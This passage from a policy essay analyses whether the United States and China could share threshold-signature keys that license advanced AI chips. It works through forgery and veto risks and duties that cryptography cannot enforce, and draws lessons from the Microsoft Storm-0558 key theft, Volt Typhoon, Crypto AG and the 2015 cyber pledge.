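Congress was moving in the same direction. By early December, its leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would require a way to locate exported chips but not a way to disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, planned to propose operating licences for advanced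 chips in 2027. These measures would give Washington more control over chips that might reach China, but would not share that control with Beijing.

The parts that a US–China scheme would need most are still proposals. According to CNAS, commercial security features are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for protection against attackers that may include states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes the tamper-proof processors behind flexible hardware-enabled guarantees as "conceptual hardware modules".

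Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. He rated hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development, and joint control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest rating. No prototype of joint control exists. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signers or what a chip should do when a signer fails to respond.

### Has anyone proposed a US–China key?

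None of these works appears to propose that the United States and China in particular share a key. Several propose control by more than one party, but they either do not specify the parties or concern other countries.

CNAS proposes that the manufacturer or a regulator renew each chip's licence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips require periodic authorisation from the provider of the computing power. It would also have Washington urge China to safeguard its own chips. The two countries would then have parallel systems and no shared key.

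*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would distribute the power to start a large training run among several parties, which it compares to distributing a veto. But the parties would belong to an agreement among chip-producing states, and in its example, China is a place to which somebody might divert a chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a chip might run a workload only after every party had signed it. It compares this to nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open, and says that such control may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

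Petrie's 2024 paper proposes letting several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of them, sign each licence. His 2025 paper doesn't specify an authority but mentions domestic regulators and members of an international agreement as options.

The closest proposal to a US–China scheme is in Aarne and Petrie (2025), *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose that every "approver" must sign any change to the chips' rules, and expect the approvers to be major states or groups of states. They also analyse an AI race between "two major states or blocs". Their proposal is general, so applying it to the United States and China goes beyond the paper, although it is easy to imagine the two countries in those roles.

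### Dividing a key

Joint custody means that no holder can produce a valid signature alone. One way to achieve this is a threshold signature, which requires at least k of the n holders of key shares to take part. In a 2-of-3 design, for example, any two of the three holders can sign.

For example, suppose the secret is 7, which is the value of the line y = 7 + 4x at x = 0. One government receives the point (1, 11), another receives (2, 15), and a third receives (3, 19). Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point fits lines with every possible value at x = 0, so a government with only one point learns nothing about the secret. A 3-of-5 design uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

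Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. The holders can create their shares jointly, so nobody ever has the whole key, and they can sign without assembling it. Each holder computes part of the signature from its own share, and the parts combine into one signature that the chip checks in the usual way.

Each holder could instead have a complete key, and the chip could count the valid signatures it received, an arrangement called a multisignature. A thief would have to steal as many keys as they would shares of a split key, but a forgery would leave better evidence. An ordinary threshold signature does not show who took part. With separate signatures, a forged licence would carry the signature of each holder whose key was stolen, and those holders would know they had never approved it.

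### The chance of a forged signature

Suppose one holder is dishonest and has a 10% chance each year of stealing each of the other shares, with each theft succeeding or failing independently. The 10% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real risk.

Under 2-of-2, the dishonest holder must steal the only other share, so it has a 10% chance of being able to forge a signature. Under 2-of-3, it needs to steal only one of the two other shares. The chance that it steals neither is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so adding a third government raises the chance of forgery to 19%, nearly double.

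Under a 3-of-5 scheme, the dishonest holder needs at least two of the four other shares. It has a 65.6% chance (0.9⁴) of stealing none and a 29.2% chance (4 × 0.1 × 0.9³) of stealing exactly one, which leaves about a 5% chance of stealing two or more.

| Design | Other shares a thief needs | Chance of forgery in a year | If one government refuses to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | The only other share | 10% | Nobody can sign |
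| 2-of-3 | One of two | 19% | The other two can sign |
| 3-of-5 | Two of four | About 5% | Any three of the other four can sign |

The low figure for 3-of-5 depends heavily on each share's risk of theft being independent of the others. If all five governments kept their shares in the same type of device, one flaw might expose them all. A 10% yearly chance of someone finding such a flaw would raise the yearly risk of forgery to at least 10%, however many shares the thief needed.

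A friendly government might also hand over its share willingly. If Washington had one cooperative ally among the other four holders, it would need to steal only one of the remaining three shares, and its chance would rise to 27%. With two allies, it would not need to steal any. The same is true of Beijing, so the two governments would probably find it hard to agree on the other three members.

### When one government refuses to sign

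A government might withhold its signature from a training run because it thinks the run is dangerous, which would be a legitimate safety measure. But it could also do so to win concessions on tariffs.

Under a 2-of-2 scheme, either government can block every new signature by refusing to sign. Chips then keep running until their current approvals expire and stop, in both countries if the scheme covers both. Under 2-of-3, two governments can keep signing if the third refuses, so they can also impose a rule on it. Under 3-of-5, blocking a signature takes three refusals.

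Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. They note that a majority could write a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one country. To give Washington and Beijing a veto, the scheme could require signatures from both, plus one of three other governments. To forge approval, either of the two would then have to steal the other's share and one of the remaining three. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of this is 10% × 27%, or about 2.7%. This lowers the risk of forgery, but Washington and Beijing could each still halt the system.

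The harm from a refusal to sign depends on how long existing approvals last. With the sample licence in Petrie's 2024 design, a busy chip would stop within six days. Aarne and Petrie give the example of firmware that expires after three months, which would give diplomats more time. Short approvals let governments stop dangerous work sooner, but they also strengthen the threat to withhold a signature. That threat would be stronger against the country with more chips in the scheme, because a shutdown would harm it more.

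Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority of approvers could extend the current firmware when they cannot all agree on a replacement. This does not help when there are only two approvers, because a majority of two is both of them. If one signature were enough for an extension, either government could secretly keep the old rules running in some of its data centres after agreeing to stricter ones. Requiring both signatures would still let either government refuse to sign in order to extract concessions.

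Another option is to let chips fall back on basic rules that always permit small-scale computing. Hospitals and businesses might then keep some services running during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very difficult to build into early versions.

### The duties that remain promises

Unlike the 2015 agreement, a chip scheme could provide a way to check some of each government's promises, but each government would still have at least five duties to the other that cryptography does not fully enforce.

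| Duty | Does cryptography enforce it? | Could inspection reveal a breach? | What depends on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stealing another government's share | No | Rarely, unless a forged signature comes to light | Almost everything |
| Not hiding another way into the chip | No | Sometimes, through design reviews and tests of sample chips | That no flaw is subtle enough to escape review |
| Not withholding signatures for advantage | No, though some designs let the others proceed | The refusal is visible but the motive is not | The reason for refusing |
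| Not diverting chips beyond the scheme | Partly, because chips in the scheme need licences | Often, through registries, site visits and location checks | That nobody has a secret stock of other chips |
| Reporting a lost share | No | Rarely | Almost everything |

#### Theft of a share

A chip cannot distinguish a signature made with a stolen share from one that every holder approved, so each government would have to protect its own share. Petrie recommends strict control over who enters the building and certified security modules, devices that can sign without releasing the key. Inspectors from the other government could confirm that such a device exists. But the more they learned about its protections, the more they could help their own government's hackers, so neither government would let the other's inspectors see much.

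The governments could also keep a shared log of every licence they sign. A valid licence missing from the log would be strong evidence of forgery. Somebody would first have to find it, though, and a dishonest government would use forged licences where inspectors do not go.

#### A hidden way into the chip

A backdoor would let a government bypass the signature check, so dividing the key would not protect against it. Aarne and Petrie propose that experts from all sides design the critical parts together and justify every choice. Inspectors would then compare randomly selected finished chips with the approved design.

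Sampling is much better at exposing large-scale tampering than at finding a few altered chips. Inspectors who examined one chip in every thousand would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered chip if 1,000 had been altered, but only about a 10% chance if 100 had been. Sampling would also miss a flaw in the approved design, because every chip would have the flaw and still match the plans.

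If the two sides cannot work together, each could supply its own security processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost from perhaps 5% to 10%. The two governments would still have to trust the enclosure around both processors.

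#### A refusal for advantage

No inspection can establish why a government refused to sign, just as none could establish intent under the 2015 pledge. A treaty could require a written safety reason within a few days, but officials could always write one, whatever their real motive. The other government would have to judge the refusal from its timing and from events in trade talks.

#### Chips outside the scheme

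Technology helps most with the duty to prevent diversion. A chip moved to a secret data centre would still need new licences, which the governments could deny once they knew the chip was missing. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem", because a government might claim that it had lost the chips by accident. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act as introduced would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

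Licences have no effect on a chip made without the mechanism, so the US and China would each have to declare their older AI chips and allow some oversight of their chip factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it likely that many AI agreements can be verified, but only with substantial political will and some participation from the countries under scrutiny.

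#### A lost share

A government that discovers the theft of its key share has a strong reason to report it, because it no longer has a real veto. But a report would reveal a security failure, might expose how the government detected the theft, and could halt licensing during the investigation. If the thief only copied the share, an inspector would find nothing missing.

Replacing the shares regularly can limit the damage if a theft goes unreported. The holders can create new shares for the same public key, which makes any single old share useless. In the 3-of-5 example, a thief who could collect shares for five years would have a 54% chance of obtaining enough to forge a signature. If the holders replaced the shares every year, the chance would fall to 24%. Under 2-of-2, the five-year chance would be 41% with or without replacement, because the thief could use the first stolen share immediately.

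### The incentive to cheat

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a government would keep such an agreement. They assign a value of 1 to continued cooperation and 0 to both losing an AI race and suffering a catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is better than cooperating only if the first government to cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning.

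The result is sensitive to how much a government wants to win. If winning is worth 2, cheating is the better choice at any chance above 56%. The two governments in the model are also identical and have only two choices each, so the model shows what the decision depends on but cannot predict what Washington or Beijing would do.

Shared control could make cheating more advantageous. Under a 2-of-2 key, a government that caught the other cheating would need the cheater's signature to lift the limits on its own chips. If the two governments only verified each other's conduct, it could abandon the limits as soon as it detected the breach. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one that locks the rules into the chips, if the verification works. For two governments that distrust each other, shared attestation may be a safer first step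 than a shared key.

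## How far the 2015 record bears on shared chip keys

The 2015 pledge covered secret conduct, and the two governments set up no way to check compliance. A chip would at least check that the signature was valid each time it received a licence. The 2015 record is therefore most useful for judging whether governments would fulfil the duties that a chip can't enforce, such as leaving the other government's key share alone.

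Even there the comparison is imperfect, because the pledge prohibited theft meant to help companies, while a government that stole a key share would be spying on another government for its own security. Neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to stop that kind of spying. James Clapper even expressed grudging admiration for the theft of American personnel records in 2015. A chip agreement would ask more of both governments than the pledge did, because it would have to forbid something they regard as normal.

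### Who would notice, and what they could do

| | Breaking the 2015 pledge | Refusing to sign for advantage | Stealing a share or hiding a way into the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Security companies see some break-ins; intelligence agencies may learn the purpose | Both governments see the refusal, though not the motive | Perhaps only the thief |
| How fast | Months or years | Within days | Possibly never |
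| What it gains | A company's designs or bids | Leverage in another dispute | Secret use of chips beyond the agreed limits, or the power to disable them |
| What it costs | Through 2018, criminal charges but no sanctions | Retaliation, and perhaps a shutdown on both sides | The end of the scheme, if anyone finds out |
| How the victim can respond | Slowly, and it can't recover the secrets | By refusing in turn or leaving the scheme | By replacing shares or chips, after discovery |

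A forged licence would be better evidence than almost anything in the 2015 dispute. If American inspectors found a chip running on a licence that Washington had never approved, they could publish the file, and anyone with the public key could confirm that the signature was valid without trusting an American intelligence service. The test of intent that made breaches of the 2015 pledge so hard to prove would no longer apply, because any unapproved signature would break the agreement regardless of motive.

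Attribution would still be difficult. If the scheme used an ordinary threshold signature, Beijing could claim that Washington had stolen the Chinese share and forged the licence to frame China. The chip's location would help to settle the dispute, because Beijing would find it hard to explain a forged licence on a chip in an undeclared Chinese data centre. A forged licence on a chip that American officials had kept in a warehouse would prove very little.

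Cheating would also be worth much more. The hackers who broke into Trimble in 2016 stole the plans for one product. With forged licences, a government could secretly train AI models beyond the agreed limit while its rival kept to it. A penalty deters only if the cheater expects it to outweigh the gain, so a larger gain calls for better detection or a heavier penalty. Past behaviour over a positioning device or a railway contract is therefore a poor guide to how a government would behave with so much more at stake.

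A stolen design harms one company, but a forged firmware signature could also do wider damage, because it would be valid on every chip that accepts the same key. An attacker might use it to lock all of those chips at once. The attacker would still have to get the firmware onto the chips, either through their owners' networks or through a supplier's update service.

### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

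Hackers linked to China have already used a stolen signing key against the American government. In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest public account. The board was a US government panel of officials and private experts. Its deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had reported the first Chinese intrusions after the 2015 summit. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as disinformation.

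Microsoft's email service admits anyone who presents a valid token, a short digital pass that Microsoft signs. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the tokens open government and company accounts as well, so the hackers could enter almost any account on the service. They read the mail of Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department runs the chip export controls, and of Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador in Beijing. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

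The State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June, a month after the first known use of the key. Microsoft had not noticed it. The forged tokens had passed the signature check, but the department's security staff had written an alert that picked up the hackers' unusual access to mailboxes. The alert searched a log of who had opened which mailbox, and only customers who paid for a premium licence could see that log.

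A chip scheme would face the same problem. A forged licence would also pass the signature check, so a shared log of approved licences would help only if somebody kept comparing it with the licences chips were using.

According to the board, Microsoft also could not determine how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, soon realised it had no evidence for this, but did not correct the post until the following March. This weakens any promise to report a lost share, because even an honest holder may not know that it has lost one.

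Storm-0558 had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the account of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects this intrusion is connected to the stolen key but gave the board no specific evidence. If the hackers took the key then, nearly two years passed before its first known use.

By 2023 the key should no longer have worked. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but ran into technical difficulties. It replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Governments that shared a chip key might well put off replacing their shares for a similar reason. Replacing them every year limits the harm from a theft, but a replacement that went wrong could halt licensing for every data centre in the scheme.

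The comparison with a shared chip key has limits. Microsoft held the whole key, so one theft was enough, while under joint custody a thief would have to obtain at least one share from somebody else. The board also found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so a careful holder should do better. But Microsoft could stop the abuse within days of learning about it because it ran the servers that accepted the key. Nobody could cancel a public key that way if it were permanently built into millions of chips.

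### Access held in reserve

A government might steal a share and leave it unused for years. In February 2024, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the systems of American communications, energy, transport and water operators and had similarly held their access, in some cases for at least five years. These networks held little of value for ordinary spying. The American agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services during a crisis or war.

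Volt Typhoon was hard to find because it mostly used administrators' own tools and passwords, which left little malicious software to detect. China denied responsibility, and its national computer virus centre accused Washington of inventing the story.

The pledge did not cover any of this, since the hackers were not after business secrets. In 2015 both governments welcomed a UN report that asked states not to damage each other's critical infrastructure, but hackers who gain access without doing damage do not breach that request. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that American hackers had also placed malware in Russia's power grid, which Trump denied.

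Volt Typhoon suggests that Chinese agencies will invest in access they may never use, so a quiet period could mean that a partner is keeping a stolen key share for a crisis. It also shows how an attacker might deliver forged firmware. A government with a stolen share could sign an update that locks the chips, and hackers already inside the data centres could install it, though neither the share nor the hackers' access would be much use alone.

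### Why Beijing would doubt American custody

China has its own precedent to worry about. In February 2020 the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold more than 100 governments machines with weaknesses that let its owners read many of the messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. China was not a customer, but Chinese officials can easily see how the case applies to an American chip.

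Crypto AG's customers could examine the machines they had bought, and some grew suspicious, yet the operation lasted for decades. The machines did encrypt messages, but the mathematics contained a flaw that a buyer without first-rate codebreakers was unlikely to find. Switzerland's neutrality had been part of the appeal, so the case also counts against the simple remedy of giving a neutral country the deciding share of chip keys. Beijing would want to know who really controlled the neutral holder and who had made its equipment.

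#### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that the company designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator claimed that Nvidia had mature technology to locate chips and turn them off remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). It attributed the claim to unnamed American AI experts and published no technical proof. It also pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

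A summons demands an explanation from a company but does not find it at fault. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty and that the fines involved would be small. A formal security review could have done Nvidia far more harm. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in 2023, and operators of critical infrastructure in China had to stop buying its products.

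The regulator may have had several motives. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism grew after American officials described the chip as fourth-rate and argued that selling it would hold back Huawei, which makes rival chips. Questioning Nvidia could have helped Huawei or given Beijing something to bargain with. But the security concern was also plausible. Ten days before the summons, the MSS had publicly warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested Chinese hardware for the most sensitive posts.

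Beyond its denial, Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its example was the Clipper Chip, which the American government introduced in 1993. The NSA had designed the chip to encrypt calls while letting officials decrypt them, and the government planned to split each chip's key between two of its own agencies. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and few people wanted one that the government could unlock.

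Nvidia sells chips, so it has an obvious interest in opposing controls on them. Its objection to secret backdoors doesn't apply to a licence system that both governments know about and have inspected. The worry about a single point of failure remains, because a disclosed off-switch can be as damaging as a secret one if the wrong people obtain the key. Joint custody of the key reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

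Later reports gave Beijing more reason to believe part of its accusation. Congressman Bill Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could build the tracking the Chip Security Act would require. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. In March of that year, the industry's trade association had called the requirements potentially infeasible. Foster's account is about what Nvidia could build, so it does not show that the H20 contained a tracker, and it does not cover remote shutdown. The US Commerce Department will also use the location checks that Nvidia is imposing on some overseas cloud providers for audits, according to CBS News.

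Beijing also objects to how Washington uses its existing controls. The November 2026 chip rules gave overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies 90 days to obtain licences, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the paper that domestic pressure and power struggles between departments were driving American policy. If he is right, a Chinese official would have to ask whether the American holder of a chip key could resist the same pressure.

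American officials have similar fears about the manufacturer. In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies believed the MSS had recruited a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive. The Tribune's *"Smear campaign against China"* (2026) records Beijing's denial and a statement from Nvidia's board that it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised the company's secrets. The allegation is unproven, and the account does not mention signing keys. But a company that could use its firmware key to change the licensing rules would be an obvious target for both countries' spies.

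### What three quiet years would prove

If a partner might be hiding its cheating, time without a scandal is reassuring only to the extent that cheating would have been detected. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, that a dishonest partner cheats every year, and that an honest partner never sets off a false alarm.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 such partners, 1,000 are honest and 1,000 are dishonest. If each dishonest partner has a 30% chance of being caught each year, 700 remain uncaught after one year, 490 after two and 343 after three. At that point, 1,343 partners have a clean record, and 1,000 of them are honest. Three years with a clean record thus raise the chance that a partner is honest from 50% to about 74%.

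If the yearly chance of detection is 90%, only one of the 1,000 cheats goes undetected for three years. A partner with a clean record is then about 99.9% likely to be honest.

| Chance of catching a cheat each year | Cheats who escape for three years, out of 1,000 | Chance that a partner with a clean record is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 857 | 54% |
| 30% | 343 | 74% |
| 90% | 1 | 99.9% |

The first row is probably closest to what the public could learn about the 2015 pledge. To establish a breach, investigators had to notice a theft, tie it to a government and show that it was meant to help a company. If the chances of doing these were 50%, 50% and 20%, they would establish a breach only 5% of the time. These figures are guesses, but the chance of completing all three steps can be low even if each one looks manageable.

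By the pledge's third anniversary, in September 2018, American trade officials had accused China, but nobody had published a case that clearly met all three tests. James Lewis said that most people thought the deal was holding. Prosecutors later alleged that MSS hackers in Hainan had been stealing commercial secrets since 2016, so several breaches may have occurred before the anniversary even though none had been proven.

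The NSA presumably had a better chance of detecting violations than the public did, so it could have learned more from the same quiet years. There was even less evidence about American compliance. No outsider appears to have been checking it systematically, so a Chinese reader who started with a 50% estimate that the United States was complying had little reason to change it.

For chip keys, each duty would need its own estimate of how likely a violation is to be detected. The chance might be high for moving registered chips to a secret site, if location checks and inspections worked, but low for stealing a share of the key. Three years without a detected violation could therefore justify confidence that the chips were where they should be, but almost no confidence that the key was safe.

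The calculation also assumes that a dishonest partner cheats every year. If half of the 1,000 dishonest partners instead did nothing while they waited for a crisis, about 500 would have a clean record after three years, even with 90% detection. The chance that a partner with a clean record was honest would then be only 67%. Better detection would barely raise that figure, because the partners who waited would not yet have cheated.

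### Four readings of the record

Most people who draw lessons from the 2015 agreement study hacking. David Mussington used it to argue for verification, Scott Harold to warn about tactical compliance, and Adam Segal and Lorand Laskai to urge sanctions. Recent proposals for AI talks tend to draw on other precedents. R Street Institute argues from naval and biological arms control. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) takes the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as its model. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, draws on both that statement and the failure of American tariffs. None of these three mentions the 2015 agreement, so applying it to chip keys goes beyond what either group of writers has argued.

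#### Sign nothing

The 2015 record can support a case against any binding deal. The pledge was narrow, and Beijing said it had no commercial hacking to give up. Xi made it in person while under threat of sanctions. Yet if the later charges are accurate, an MSS bureau was breaking the pledge within about a year. A chip agreement would require more and offer a bigger reward for cheating.

R Street Institute also warns that a country that honors limits could lose out to one that abandons or evades them. When Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934, the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but cheated in secret, so the countries that complied did not see the danger. R Street would accept a crisis channel or voluntary norms, but not enforceable limits.

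The 2015 agreement is weak support for that argument. The United States claimed it had never spied to help its companies, so keeping its word should have required little change. Its main concession was to hold back sanctions it could still have imposed later. The pledge was also not legally binding, so its failure cannot show that binding agreements fail. R Street's worry applies more to a shared key than to the pledge. An honest government bound by a 2-of-2 key would be worse off than the naval powers, which could at least start building ships again.

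#### Pressure buys time

Rob Joyce thought the agreement had been worth making even though he believed China was violating it. Intrusions fell sharply in the weeks before the summit, when the threat of sanctions was greatest. On this reading, a government doesn't need to trust its partner as long as it can punish cheating, and even two or three years of restraint might be valuable while AI is changing quickly.

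Most of the decline in hacking began before the sanctions threat, and Washington let the threat fade. A chip key would have to stay safe for as long as the chips were in use, through changes of president and perhaps a military crisis.

Expiring licences offer a partial answer. Imposing sanctions in 2015 required a political decision, which Washington kept putting off. A chip that stops working when its licence expires needs no such decision, because either government can impose the penalty by doing nothing. But the penalty may hurt both sides. A government whose own hospitals and companies depended on the chips might keep signing renewals for a partner it suspected, just as the Trump administration paused sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect its trade truce.

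#### Check before you trust

Mussington's diagnosis, that the two governments lacked agreed facts, is the most hopeful for chip governance because attestation, licence logs and site visits would supply some of those facts. The two governments could also work on these methods before agreeing on any limits. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites as a precedent the technical cooperation between Washington and Moscow on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data.

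Engineers would need to take part in that work. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, suffered because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The mismatch may have been smaller than that, since Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, list China's science, industry and internet regulators among the delegation. They propose that American national laboratories help run unofficial talks that include more scientists.

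Better verification would not have been enough to make the whole pledge work, because it could not have established intent. China's missed Phase One purchases also show that a government can openly fall short of a commitment and face few consequences. For chips, verification is most promising for checking location, firmware and licences, and least promising for detecting a stolen key share. The 2015 agreement lacked verification, but adding it would still leave some of the most dangerous forms of cheating unchecked.

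#### A poor guide to chips

One can also argue that the 2015 agreement is a poor comparison, because the two governments disagreed about whether commercial spying was a separate category at all, while both might see an uncontrolled AI system as a danger to themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its 2024 position on nuclear weapons depend on the other's. Each already thought human control of these weapons was sensible, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Neither side has much reason to cheat on a rule it would follow anyway.

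China Focus argues that tariffs failed partly because they had to reach tens of thousands of exporters who could reroute their goods, whereas perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries control the most advanced AI. The essay recommends early, narrow rules, including tests for dangerous capabilities before release. It says the 2024 nuclear statement was more than the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years, but this overlooks the pledge, ministerial dialogue and hotline they agreed on in 2015.

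These arguments support talks about AI safety more strongly than they support shared keys. A government may want to prevent an AI accident out of self-interest and still want to hold the only working off-switch. Having only a small number of laboratories makes inspection easier, but it does not stop an intelligence service from stealing a key share.

The agencies guarding the chip keys would also overlap with those trying to steal them. The MSS would be a natural choice both to guard China's key share and to go after America's, and the NSA would be in the same position in Washington. The MSS took part in the 2015 cybercrime dialogue while, according to American prosecutors, its Hainan bureau was recruiting hackers and preparing to steal from companies. The 2015 record can't show how often either agency would succeed in stealing the other country's share, but it does show that a government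 can send an agency to discuss restraint while part of that agency continues the conduct under discussion.
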